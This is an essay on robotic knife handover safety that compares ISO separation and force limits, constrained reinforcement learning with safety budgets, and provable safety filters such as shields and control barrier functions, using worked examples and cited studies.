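With boundaries at 0.32 m and 0.74 m, an arm that normally moves at 0.5 m/s would slow to 0.33 m/s when the blade was 0.60 m from the face. If the blade stayed at that distance throughout, the detour would take 4.8 seconds instead of 3.2. On the direct path, the arm would stop well before the blade came within 0.15 m of the face.

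The rule covers the person's whole body, including the hand that has to reach the handle, so the arm must stop 0.32 m from the hand and wait for the person to reach across the gap. The waiting point does not depend on anyone's forecast, but a robot that follows the rule strictly can never place a knife in someone's hand.

*Collaborative Robotics and Collision Avoidance in Human-Robot Shared Workspaces* (Akbari, 2025) describes a simulated arm that pauses when a person is too close and resumes only after the person has stayed clear for a while. Without that delay, a hand hovering at the boundary could make the arm stop and start repeatedly.

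A person can also injure themselves by leaning into a stationary blade. The separation formula covers only the robot's motion, so the designer still has to decide which way the knife points when the arm stops.

An engineer could switch to power and force limiting for the last 32 cm and let the arm move right up to the hand, which works well for a spoon.

### Why force limits do not make a knife safe

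According to A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, power and force limiting permits incidental contact only if it causes no pain or injury. To measure pain thresholds, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people on 29 areas of the body. ISO used the results in its limits, which therefore vary by body region.

The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can recoil. In quasi-static contact, it clamps part of the body, such as a hand against a table. People can tolerate much more force in a brief bump, as Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots explained in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

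Force alone says little about a sharp object, because the same push does more damage when it acts on a smaller area. Pressure is force divided by area. Suppose an arm pushes with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag:

- Through a padded surface of 10 cm², the pressure is 5 N/cm².
- Through 2 cm of a blade edge 0.1 mm wide, the contact area is 0.02 cm² and the pressure is 2,500 N/cm².

For the blade to exert the same pressure as the pad, the arm would have to limit its push to 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a 10 g coin. It could hardly carry out a handover with so little force, since the person pulls on the handle harder than that. IBF Solutions similarly notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits usually matter for large contact areas such as the arm's casing.

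Even the pressure limits are of little use for a real knife. They are based largely on the pressure at which pain begins, but a sliding blade can break the skin under a light touch. Later research by Germany's accident insurers, described in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, produced limits for blunt and semi-sharp impacts, but these categories don't include a kitchen knife. The approach is weaker still for the face, because knowing how hard a pad can press on someone's cheek does not help set a safe force for a blade near their eye.

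At a safety conference in 2016, Nelson Shea asked about a force-limited robot that handles a knife: "is this an acceptable collaborative application?" The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) identifies her as the convenor of an ISO robotics working group, so the people who write the rules have known about this gap for at least a decade. The 2025 text sets requirements for the shape and surfaces of whatever is at the end of the arm and requires a risk assessment of contacts between people and moving parts. For an exposed blade, a sensible assessment would rule out relying on force limits. That leaves covering the edge, keeping the person away, or stopping the arm before the person reaches it.

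### A proximity stop for a meat-cutting robot

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues at Virginia Tech tried the last option with a robot that cuts meat. They mounted an electric carving knife on a UR10, an industrial arm whose manufacturer says it complies with ISO 10218-1. Workers would have to reach into the robot's workspace to place or turn the meat.

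A camera above the arm films the area, and software looks for 21 points on the person's hand in each image. If any of these points is in a warning zone around the robot's workspace, a light turns red and the arm stops until the hand has left. If the hand is further out, where the robot cannot reach, the light turns yellow and the arm keeps moving.

To test the stop, five people each reached into the workspace ten times while the robot made cutting motions with its knife removed for safety. The system detected the hand 47 times out of 50 (94 percent, although the paper gives 96) and never stopped the arm without reason. Missing three hands in 50 would be a serious problem with a blade attached. At that rate, the arm would keep moving in 30 handovers during a shift of 500.

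When the system did detect a hand, it took an average of 0.0095 seconds to stop the arm. A moving arm can hardly come to rest that quickly, so the figure probably reflects the stop command more than the full braking time. It also leaves out any delay before the software recognized the hand. The separation formula would have to include both that delay and the full braking time.

The knife has its own safety device, a force sensor in the mount. Parekh and colleagues measured the highest force during normal cutting and set the arm to stop when the sensor detected a higher one. In 20 trials with 3D-printed bones hidden in meat, the sensor detected every bone, but the arm took 2.1 seconds on average to stop, and more than 4 seconds in three trials. The researchers attribute the delay to the knife sliding along the bone.

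This sensor protects the equipment, not the worker. It distinguishes hard objects from soft ones, so it would class a hand as soft. Even if it could recognize a finger, a blade moving at just 5 cm/s would travel about 10 cm in 2.1 seconds. An earlier version of the knife had proximity sensors, which might have been more useful for protecting the worker.

Twenty experts, half from meat processing and half from robotics, then watched the complete system slice a pork loin and trim the chops. Seventeen preferred the automatic stop to a manual emergency button. The group also reported less concern about safety after the demonstration than before, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). A button that someone has to press is a weak comparison when a hand is already near the knife, and the experts' responses measure their confidence in the system more than how well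 it protects people.

During the handover, the camera software would miss a face because it detects only hands. Stopping the arm also does not switch off the electric knife, though Parekh and colleagues suggest adding this as a future improvement. ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards related to processing food, so it would not settle every question in a meat plant.

### The objection that fixed limits ignore context

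Critics argue that fixed limits make the robot cautious at the wrong times. The separation formula assumes that the person could walk straight at the arm at any moment, even if they are sitting down. If the only risk were someone leaning forward at 0.5 m/s, the distance before allowances would be 0.25 m instead of 0.58 m. The formula also gives the same distance whether the person is watching the arm and holding out a hand or looking the other way.

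Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame such conservative assumptions for unnecessary halts. They propose using a person's measured acceleration, rather than the usual assumption of constant speed, to predict how close the person would come while the robot was stopping. Their method still works within ISO's guidelines, so at least some of the wasted time comes from crude predictions rather than from fixed limits themselves.

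Designers can also position the zones according to how people use a workplace. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people stand in a robot cell over time, redrawing the zones to match, and comparing the new layout with the old on cost, cycle time and space. The formula still sets the required distance, but the cell has fewer interruptions if its layout keeps people out of the zones.

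Safety engineers reply that context belongs in the risk assessment, where someone has to write it down, and that the resulting limits can be audited. An inspector can time the arm's reaction, measure how far it travels while braking, and calculate the 0.58 m independently. For contact, ISO (2023) specifies how to measure force and pressure and how to calibrate the instruments. Nobody can check λ = 5 in this way, and a learned policy is even harder to inspect because its behaviour in one situation may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the next.

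This is a strong argument when a mistake could blind someone. A fixed limit also helps the person in the chair, who cannot judge an algorithm but can understand that the arm must stop before it comes within 32 cm of them. Looking up the rule is harder, because ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for Part 2.

An audit can show that a robot keeps to its limits, but not that the limits are right. Engineers judged how much risk was acceptable when they chose 1.6 m/s as a reasonable speed for a person and the onset of pain as a reasonable limit for contact. They made these judgements openly and in advance, which is better than hiding them in a weight that a production engineer can change.

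The assessment also covers only the application it was carried out for. Suppose a company installs an arm to pass spoons, with force limits that suit spoons, and a worker later puts a knife in the tray. The arm's force and distance readings would not change, and it would carry the blade to a person's hand.

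## The case for a safety budget in reinforcement learning

A safety budget also sets a limit before the robot tries to be quick, but the limit applies to average exposure over many handovers instead of distance at each moment. In reinforcement learning, researchers build this limit into the problem the robot learns to solve.

### A limit instead of a price

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It takes an ordinary MDP and adds a safety cost, which the robot counts separately from its reward, and a budget d for that cost:

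maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total safety cost ≤ d

In the handover, the reward is the negative of the time, and the safety cost is the exposure. "Expected" means averaged over everything that can vary between handovers, including the person's movements and any randomness in the arm's actions. A task can have several safety costs, each with its own budget.

Achiam and colleagues argue that designers often find it easier to state a constraint than to get the behaviour they want from a reward alone. A designer who does not know how many seconds a metre of exposure is worth may still know how much exposure is too much. The budget also still works after the change that made the weighted sum fail. If the production engineer doubles the weight on time, the same policies stay within budget, and the quickest of them is still the best.

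In one simulation, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot accumulated very high safety costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided those costs but never learned to earn any reward. With a safety budget, the designer would not have had to search for a workable penalty between 1 and 5.

The budget still needs a sensible unit. A mean exposure of 0.07 m per handover is hardly more intuitive than λ = 5. Many researchers instead count violations, such as the blade coming within 0.50 m, so that the budget becomes a frequency. This is easier to understand, but a pass at 0.49 m counts as much as one at 0.15 m.

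### How the Lagrangian method finds the price

The oldest way to solve such problems takes its name from the 18th-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It brings back the weighted sum but adjusts λ, now called the multiplier, automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a starting value for λ, often zero.
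2. Find the policy with the lowest time + λ × exposure.
3. Run this policy and measure its mean exposure.
4. Change λ according to the result, and go back to step 2.

The rule for the change is:

new λ = old λ + step size × (mean exposure − budget), or zero if this is negative

The price therefore rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under. With a budget of 0.07 m and a step size of 5, the handover goes like this:

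| Round | λ | Path | Exposure | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Direct | 0.35 m | +1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | Direct | 0.35 m | +1.40 |
| 3 | 2.80 | Direct | 0.35 m | +1.40 |
| 4 | 4.20 | Detour | 0 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 3.85 | Detour | 0 | −0.35 |
| 6 | 3.50 | Detour | 0 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 3.15 | Direct | 0.35 m | +1.40 |
| 8 to 11 | 4.55 down to 3.50 | Detour | 0 | −0.35 each time |
| 12 | 3.15 | Direct | 0.35 m | +1.40 |

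From round 7 onwards, the arm repeatedly takes the direct path once and then the detour four times. Its average exposure is exactly 0.07 m, but λ never settles. If an engineer stopped training at round 11, the arm would always take the detour, but if they stopped at round 12, it would always pass near the face.

A smaller step size would not fix this. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in another. No fixed combination of rewards ensures that the robot learns to do this. In the handover, the two paths score the same when λ is about 3.43, so at that value the weighted sum gives the arm no reason to prefer one mix of paths to another.

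They solve this by continuing to adjust λ after training, while the robot works. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a robot that does this will meet its budget in the long run. For the knife, though, four careful handovers allow the arm one close pass. Their procedure also starts with λ at zero, so a newly installed arm would begin with three close passes in a row.

Large neural networks make this harder in practice because the policy takes time to respond when the multiplier λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the robot exceed its budget. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used a method from control engineering to make λ also respond to how far the robot was currently over budget and how fast that amount was changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a further refinement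 that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but its experiments were all in simulation.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted a robot to respect its budget throughout training, and not only at the end. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), improves a policy in small steps:

- It runs the current policy and estimates how small changes would affect the reward and the safety cost.
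- It considers only new policies close to the current one, where these estimates are fairly reliable. Researchers call this neighbourhood the trust region.
- Within the region, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget.
- If no policy in the region meets the budget, it ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost.

CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at every step, so it does not depend on an earlier value that may be out of date. In simulated running and gathering tasks, it stayed close to its limits, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little.

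The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Achiam and colleagues prove that a CPO step can exceed the budget by at most √(2δ) × γε ÷ (1 − γ)². Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action could cause in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400ε, which is too loose to show that a person sitting near a knife would be safe.

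### Why the best policy passes the face one time in five

Suppose a perfect algorithm solves the handover with a budget of 0.07 m mean exposure. Let p be the share of handovers in which the arm takes the direct path:

- mean exposure = 0.35p, which must not exceed 0.07, so p can be at most 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 0.20
- mean time = 2.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 3.2 − 1.2p, which is lowest when p is as large as possible

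The optimal policy therefore takes the direct path in 20 percent of handovers, bringing the blade within 0.15 m of the face each time, and averages 2.96 seconds per handover. This meets the budget exactly, but over a shift of 500 handovers the robot makes 100 close passes to save a total of two minutes.

The algorithm is working correctly, because the constraint applies to an average. The arm can offset one dangerous handover with four safe ones, and it will do so whenever the dangerous one is quicker.

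Like the weighted sum, a budget on mean exposure does not lead the arm to take the earlier compromise path, which takes 2.8 seconds and has an exposure of 0.175 m. If a designer sets the budget at 0.175 m, the arm can meet it in less time by choosing between the direct path and the detour at random, with equal probability. Its mean exposure is then also 0.175 m, but it takes 2.6 seconds on average.

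The budget also applies to an average across people. If the arm serves five benches equally often and clutter at one of them adds a second to the detour, the quickest policy within a budget of 0.07 m always takes the direct path at the cluttered bench and the detour everywhere else. The worker there has the knife near their face at every handover, even though the workshop as a whole is within budget.

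### Stricter limits and what they cost in learning

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a robot from trading safe runs against dangerous ones. Applied to the two original paths, they give:

| Constraint | Share of direct passes | Mean time | Close passes in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure at most 0.07 m | 20% | 2.96 s | 100 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of handovers at most 0.07 m | 2% | 3.18 s | 10 |
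| Exposure at most 0.07 m at every step | 0 | 3.20 s | 0 |
| Mean exposure of zero | 0 | 3.20 s | 0 |

The constraint on the worst 10 percent uses conditional value at risk, a tail-risk measure that averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *TRC* (2023) adapts the trust-region approach to this measure. A good overall average can no longer offset many close passes, but the arm can still make a few. Learning also needs more data, because only the worst 100 of every 1,000 practice handovers count towards the measure.

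A constraint on every step rules out close passes altogether. It also restores the compromise path, which takes 2.8 seconds and is the quickest route permitted by a limit of 0.175 m. But a single multiplier is no longer enough, because its correct value depends on where the blade is. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to supply a multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse, and the network can wrongly penalize safe states that are close to dangerous ones. An arm trained this way might avoid a separation of 0.60 m because it resembles one of 0.45 m. The paper proposes an extra penalty that takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted.

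A zero budget looks like the simplest remedy. Because exposure is never negative, its average can be zero only if exposure is zero on practically every run, so a zero budget acts as a worst-case limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that this kind of limit is equivalent to an infinite penalty on any run that breaks it.

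With a zero budget, however, every accidental exposure during training raises the Lagrangian multiplier and no amount of safe behaviour lowers it, so the arm may become far too cautious. The long-run proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also no longer applies, because it assumes that some policy can keep exposure strictly below the limit. And if the person holds out a hand 0.40 m from their face, no policy that completes the handover is within budget.

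### Budgets for robots that follow instructions

The most ambitious use of safety budgets is in vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot motion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. They defined five kinds of hazard, including getting stuck in corners, damaging fragile items and knocking down precariously placed objects, such as a knife on an edge. Each violation counted as 1 against the safety budget, whether the robot bumped a wall or knocked the knife to the floor.

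They trained the model with the Lagrangian method and compared it with FLaRe, a similar model trained only to complete the task:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Mean safety cost, FLaRe | Mean safety cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

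Safety costs fell by 84 percent across the three tasks combined, and success rose slightly. The researchers also tried four fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 10, and none that met the cost limit reached the same success rate. When they gave the robot tasks it could not complete, its average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. This is encouraging because a robot that cannot complete a task should at least do no damage.

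Zhang and colleagues chose the budget in a less principled way, setting it at 20 percent of the cost that FLaRe had incurred on the first task, which came to 2.32. The success rate was 86 percent with this budget, compared with 82 percent when they set the budget at 10 percent of FLaRe's cost and 87 percent when they set it at 50 percent. Basing the budget on a careless robot's cost is convenient for an experiment, but it has no connection with how much harm anyone would accept.

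The budget also held only under conditions like those in training. When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, the average cost on the first task rose to 3.10, well over the limit. A version trained in single rooms without the special hazards had a cost of 5.01. A robot that had never practised near faces would presumably also exceed its budget when using a knife near one.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested SafeVLA by a stricter standard, counting a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. SafeVLA met this standard in 59 percent of runs on the navigation task, with an average cost of 1.82. If the two set-ups match, more than a quarter of the runs in the original test reached the goal but broke a safety rule on the way.

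Tayal and Nambi judge safety by the worst moment instead of the average. Their system learns to estimate, for each situation and action, how close to danger the robot would later come even if it acted as safely as possible. If the robot would stay far enough from danger, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores that reward and teaches the robot to get back to safety. For the knife, the direct path falls 0.35 m short of the margin at its worst moment. Safe handovers cannot make up for this shortfall, however rarely the arm takes that path.

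In five simulated environments, this raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points over SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report a 57 percent reduction in safety cost, although averaging their figures task by task gives about 47 percent. In the environment most like a handover, where an arm reaches past an upright obstacle on a table, the success rate rose from 34 to 45 percent and the average safety cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5.

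They also found that the results depended heavily on the signal the robot learned from. They had an AI model rate the danger in each camera image during training. When they replaced these ratings with a signal only for collisions, a small wheeled robot's safety cost fell by more than half, but its success rate also fell, from 54 percent of runs to 31. The robot had no warning before a collision, so it learned to avoid more than it needed to.

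None of these VLA results involved a person or a physical robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that practice on real robots is expensive and that mistakes have physical consequences. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, add that realistic data on failures and near misses are scarce. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to reduce risky practice by training the robot on video that a model predicts, including likely collisions. But *VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves nothing to enforce the limit once the robot is running.

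### A handover test with twelve people

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned policy on people. Their robot arm picks small objects, such as screws, out of a person's palm, so it may have to touch the hand. The safety limit is a contact force of 50 newtons. Their method uses a weighted sum rather than a budget, with terms for reaching the object, gentle contact, smooth motion and slowing down near the hand.

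In simulation, they compared it with CPO and with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a popular learning algorithm:

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Time | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
| Mean force on the hand | 9.9 N | 6.1 N | 14.8 N |
| Rate of safety violations | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The weighted sum clearly did better here, which is evidence against budgets always being the better choice. But Mulkana and colleagues tried five sets of weights before choosing one, and they describe no such search for the other two methods. Their trials also confirm how sensitive the results are to the weights. With no safety term, 52 percent of simulated runs exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the term cut this to 13 percent, and doubling its weight made the arm too cautious.

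Twelve people then took part in 360 handovers with a real arm. The contact force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95 percent of them. The objects were small, the participants had been told to be careful, and some moved their hands to help the arm. In a separate set of 30 reaches, the arm had missed its target by more than a centimetre half the time. The study did not measure how comfortable the handovers felt.

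The trials also cannot show that the learned policy was safe by itself, because every handover with a person used a safety filter that scaled down any movement that was too fast. Mulkana and colleagues added the filter after finding in simulation that random variation in the policy's actions could push the arm past a safe level of energy.

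## The case for a filter that overrides the learned policy

Mulkana and colleagues added their filter late, as a precaution. Engineers who favour safety filters would design the whole system around one. The learned policy could propose any action, but a separate component, simple enough for someone to check, would decide what the arm does.

With a filter that overrides the learned policy, engineers don't have to show that the policy itself is safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares how strongly different methods can assure safety. Penalties and budgets make safe behaviour likely after enough training, while a filter can guarantee it from the first training step. The guarantee holds only if engineers have a model that covers everything the robot and the people around it might do.

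Such guarantees are rare for robot arms. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers that offered them, and only three of these involved arms.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Every filter needs a test of whether an action is safe in the current state. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves the robot at least one safe action to take next.

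Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the test:

- In masking, the policy can choose only from actions that pass.
- In replacement, the policy chooses freely, and the filter swaps any action that fails for a safe one. This can be a random safe action or a prepared one, such as a stop.
- In projection, the filter swaps a failed action for the nearest safe one.

Suppose the arm can move towards or away from the person's face at up to 0.50 m/s, but the filter currently allows it to approach at no more than 0.10 m/s. The policy proposes 0.30 m/s:

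| Method | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Masking | approaches at 0.06 m/s |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from approaching at 0.10 m/s to retreating at 0.50 m/s |
| Replacement with a stop | stands still |
| Projection | approaches at 0.10 m/s |

The masking figure uses a formula that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions. It shrinks the full range of speeds to fit inside the safe range, and both ranges must have the same centre. The arm therefore cannot retreat faster than 0.10 m/s either, which is a problem near a face. Masking is easier when the robot has a short list of actions, because the filter can remove the unsafe ones.

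In tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, even though projection changes the proposed action least. Neither test involved a person, who might be alarmed by a random movement of a knife even if it was safe.

### A shield that always has a stop ready

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter of the replacement type, which they call a shield. The learned policy picks a new goal for the arm's joints every 0.2 seconds, which is often enough to plan a route around someone. It is too slow for safety, since a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.40 m in that time. The shield therefore runs a check every 0.004 seconds:

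1. It takes the next 0.004 seconds of the motion towards the policy's goal and adds a stopping manoeuvre, in which the arm brakes along the same path. The arm may brake five times as hard as in normal motion.
2. It computes the person's reachable set, which is everywhere their body could be before the arm has stopped. This assumes that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. It computes the space that the arm would sweep through in the same period.
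4. If the two never overlap, the arm makes the move. If they could overlap, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

The shield represents limbs and arm segments as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, to keep its checks fast. A check takes half a millisecond on average.

The proof of safety works by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, and makes its first move only if the shield has verified a stop from the end of that move. The same holds for every later move, so the arm always has a verified stop. If a check fails, the arm carries out that stop and returns to a safe standstill. The shield has to predict only how far the person could get, not what they will do.

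This enforces the same rule as speed and separation monitoring, but with less delay. The arm from the earlier example stops in 0.2 seconds over 0.05 m. A face moving at 2 m/s could travel 0.40 m in that time, so the arm would have to start braking about 0.45 m away. The separation formula gave 0.70 m for the same speed because it allowed 0.1 seconds for the arm to react. Frequent checks remove most of this reaction time if the sensors tracking the person are equally fast.

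Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a recording of a real person walking up to a table and using a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm in each direction and compared the same learning algorithm with and without the shield. In one experiment the arm had to reach random goals, and in the other the person blocked the shortest path.

| | Without shield | With shield |
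|---|---|---|
| Random goals: dangerous collisions | about 20% of episodes | none |
| Random goals: success | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | about 25%, even late in training | none |
| Person in the way: outcome | never learned to get around the person | learned to go around and reach the goal |

In the second experiment, the shield helped the robot learn. Every collision ended the episode, so without the shield the arm rarely got far enough to find a way around. A large penalty for collisions did not help the unshielded arm.

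With random goals, the shielded arm still failed in about 35 percent of episodes. In most of these it ran out of time, usually because the person was blocking the goal. In the rest, about 10 percent of all episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff call these collisions safe, but they would not be if the arm were holding a knife. The experiments used no physical robot, and the person was a replay of a single recorded movement, which could not step aside as a real person might.

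### Fewer sudden stops

An arm that brakes hard can unsettle the person next to it, strain its own hardware and lose time recovering. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of these stops by checking further ahead. Before the arm starts a new action, their system checks whether the whole action, followed by a stop, would be safe. If the check fails, the system immediately substitutes a random safe action or a safe target close to the original one. The shield keeps running in case this doesn't work.

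In a simulated reaching task beside a person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5 percent of steps, or ten times in a full episode of 400 steps. Adding either random replacement or projection cut this to about 0.25 percent, or once per full episode. Random replacement did not reduce performance, but projection reduced it slightly. A physical arm also moved more smoothly with the substitutions.

Training the policy to avoid interventions on its own proved harder. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions but do worse at its task. In the reaching task, a budget for interventions failed even after extensive tuning. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training, but their tasks were simpler.

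*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a shield that lets a robot arm keep moving near people and even touch them. The shield first verifies that the arm's kinetic energy is below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part concerned, and it distinguishes free contact from clamping. With this shield, the arm was significantly faster than with earlier methods. Like other contact limits, these thresholds do not make contact with a blade safe.

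### Control barrier functions

The shield lets the arm carry on as planned until a check fails, and then makes it brake. A control barrier function slows the arm gradually instead. It is a function h that is non-negative in safe states, together with a rule about how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. For the knife, let h be the distance from the blade to the face minus 0.50 m, and let α be 2 per second. The gap may then close at no more than 2 × (distance − 0.50) metres per second:

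| Distance to the face | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 m | −0.05 m | must retreat at 0.10 m/s |

If the arm always approaches at the limit, it takes 0.69 seconds to get from 0.70 m to 0.55 m. After another 0.69 seconds it is just over 0.51 m away, and it never quite reaches 0.50 m.

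A larger α lets the arm approach faster without moving the boundary. With α = 5, the arm may approach at 1.0 m/s from 0.70 m, but its speed limit at 0.50 m is still zero. A production engineer could therefore raise α without allowing the blade any closer, provided the arm can slow down as fast as the rule requires, which is harder at higher speeds.

The barrier rule limits only motion that closes the gap. If the person sits still, an arm moving in a straight line at 0.50 m/s can pass 0.60 m from their face without slowing. Under the separation rule, the arm had to slow to 0.33 m/s at that distance. But the barrier rule uses the person's measured speed, while the separation rule and the shield allow for the worst the person could do, so if the person leans forward at 0.5 m/s when the blade is 0.60 m away, the barrier rule suddenly requires the arm to retreat at 0.30 m/s.

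### The smallest change to the proposed action

Engineers usually combine a control barrier function with projection. At each moment, the filter looks for the velocity u that solves:

minimize |u − proposed velocity|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimize is a square and the limit is linear in u. Computers can solve small quadratic programs in a millisecond or two.

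Suppose the blade is 0.55 m from the person's face, and the policy proposes moving at 0.30 m/s towards the face and 0.40 m/s sideways towards the hand. The filter reduces the speed towards the face to 0.10 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Any other safe velocity would be further from the proposal. If there are several hazards, each adds its own limit to the program.

Because the filter does not plan ahead, the smallest change is not always helpful. If the policy's goal is directly behind the person's head, the policy proposes no sideways motion, so the arm creeps up to the 0.50 m boundary and stays there.

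Krasowski and colleagues also point out that a suitable h is hard to find when obstacles move. An h that depends only on the distance to one face is unusually easy to find.

### Why a filtered policy keeps pushing

At a separation of 0.55 m, the filter limits the approach to 0.10 m/s whether the policy proposes 0.30 m/s or 0.50 m/s. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor the slower one. The policy may therefore propose speeds above the limit throughout the approach. The arm's speed would then change with the limit whenever the person shifts in their seat, making the motion halting.

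Krasowski and colleagues describe several ways to train a robot when a filter alters its actions. The robot can learn from the action it proposed (with or without a penalty), the action it carried out, or both. Learning from the action it carried out correctly links the outcome to the action that caused it, but some algorithms work properly only with actions that their current policy chose.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, changed the training instead. During training, their method replaces the hard limit with a pull towards it. If a proposal exceeds the limit, then:

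softened speed = (proposed speed + κ × limit) ÷ (1 + κ)

With κ = 4 and a limit of 0.10 m/s, a proposal of 0.30 becomes 0.14 and a proposal of 0.50 becomes 0.18. The difference between them shrinks to a fifth, so the policy can still learn which proposal exceeds the limit by more. An exact filter then corrects whatever remains unsafe before the robot moves. Li and colleagues call this part SAIL.

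The method is for teams that carry something together, where each robot learns its own policy. A second part, called TALO, compares the robots' separate learning updates with an update calculated for the whole team, and corrects any separate update that would increase the difference. Each policy is a decision tree, so an engineer can see which conditions led to a proposed action.

In simulation, three carriers moved a shared load through nine courses of gates, bends and corridors:

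| | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter with TALO | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% |
| Filter with SAIL | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| SAGE (filter with both) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter alone reduced collisions by 98.5 percent, but the carriers succeeded less often and dropped the load more than twice as often as they did without it. With SAGE, they succeeded more often than the unfiltered team. With SAIL, the policies' own proposals broke a limit about half as often as with the filter alone, so the policies had learned part of the restriction. But even with SAGE, the carriers dropped the load more often than the unfiltered team did, and a person carrying one end may fear a dropped load as much as a collision.

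Li and colleagues then had two Unitree G1 humanoid robots carry a board together with a person. The filter took the person's measured movement as given and adjusted only the robots. The team made four trips in each of two formations, and each trip took about two minutes. The board tilted very little, and its smallest clearance from obstacles was 9.6 cm in one formation and 9.1 cm in the other. These trials show that the method can run on real robots, but the team did not compare it with a plain filter, and the results do not cover how the work felt to the person.

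### Protecting the whole arm and the object it holds

A filter that checks only the gripper can still let the forearm hit someone. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in another. A camera tracks the hazard, and one quadratic program keeps the arm's five ellipsoids away from the hazard's. The filter works with an existing vision-language-action model, π0.5, without retraining.

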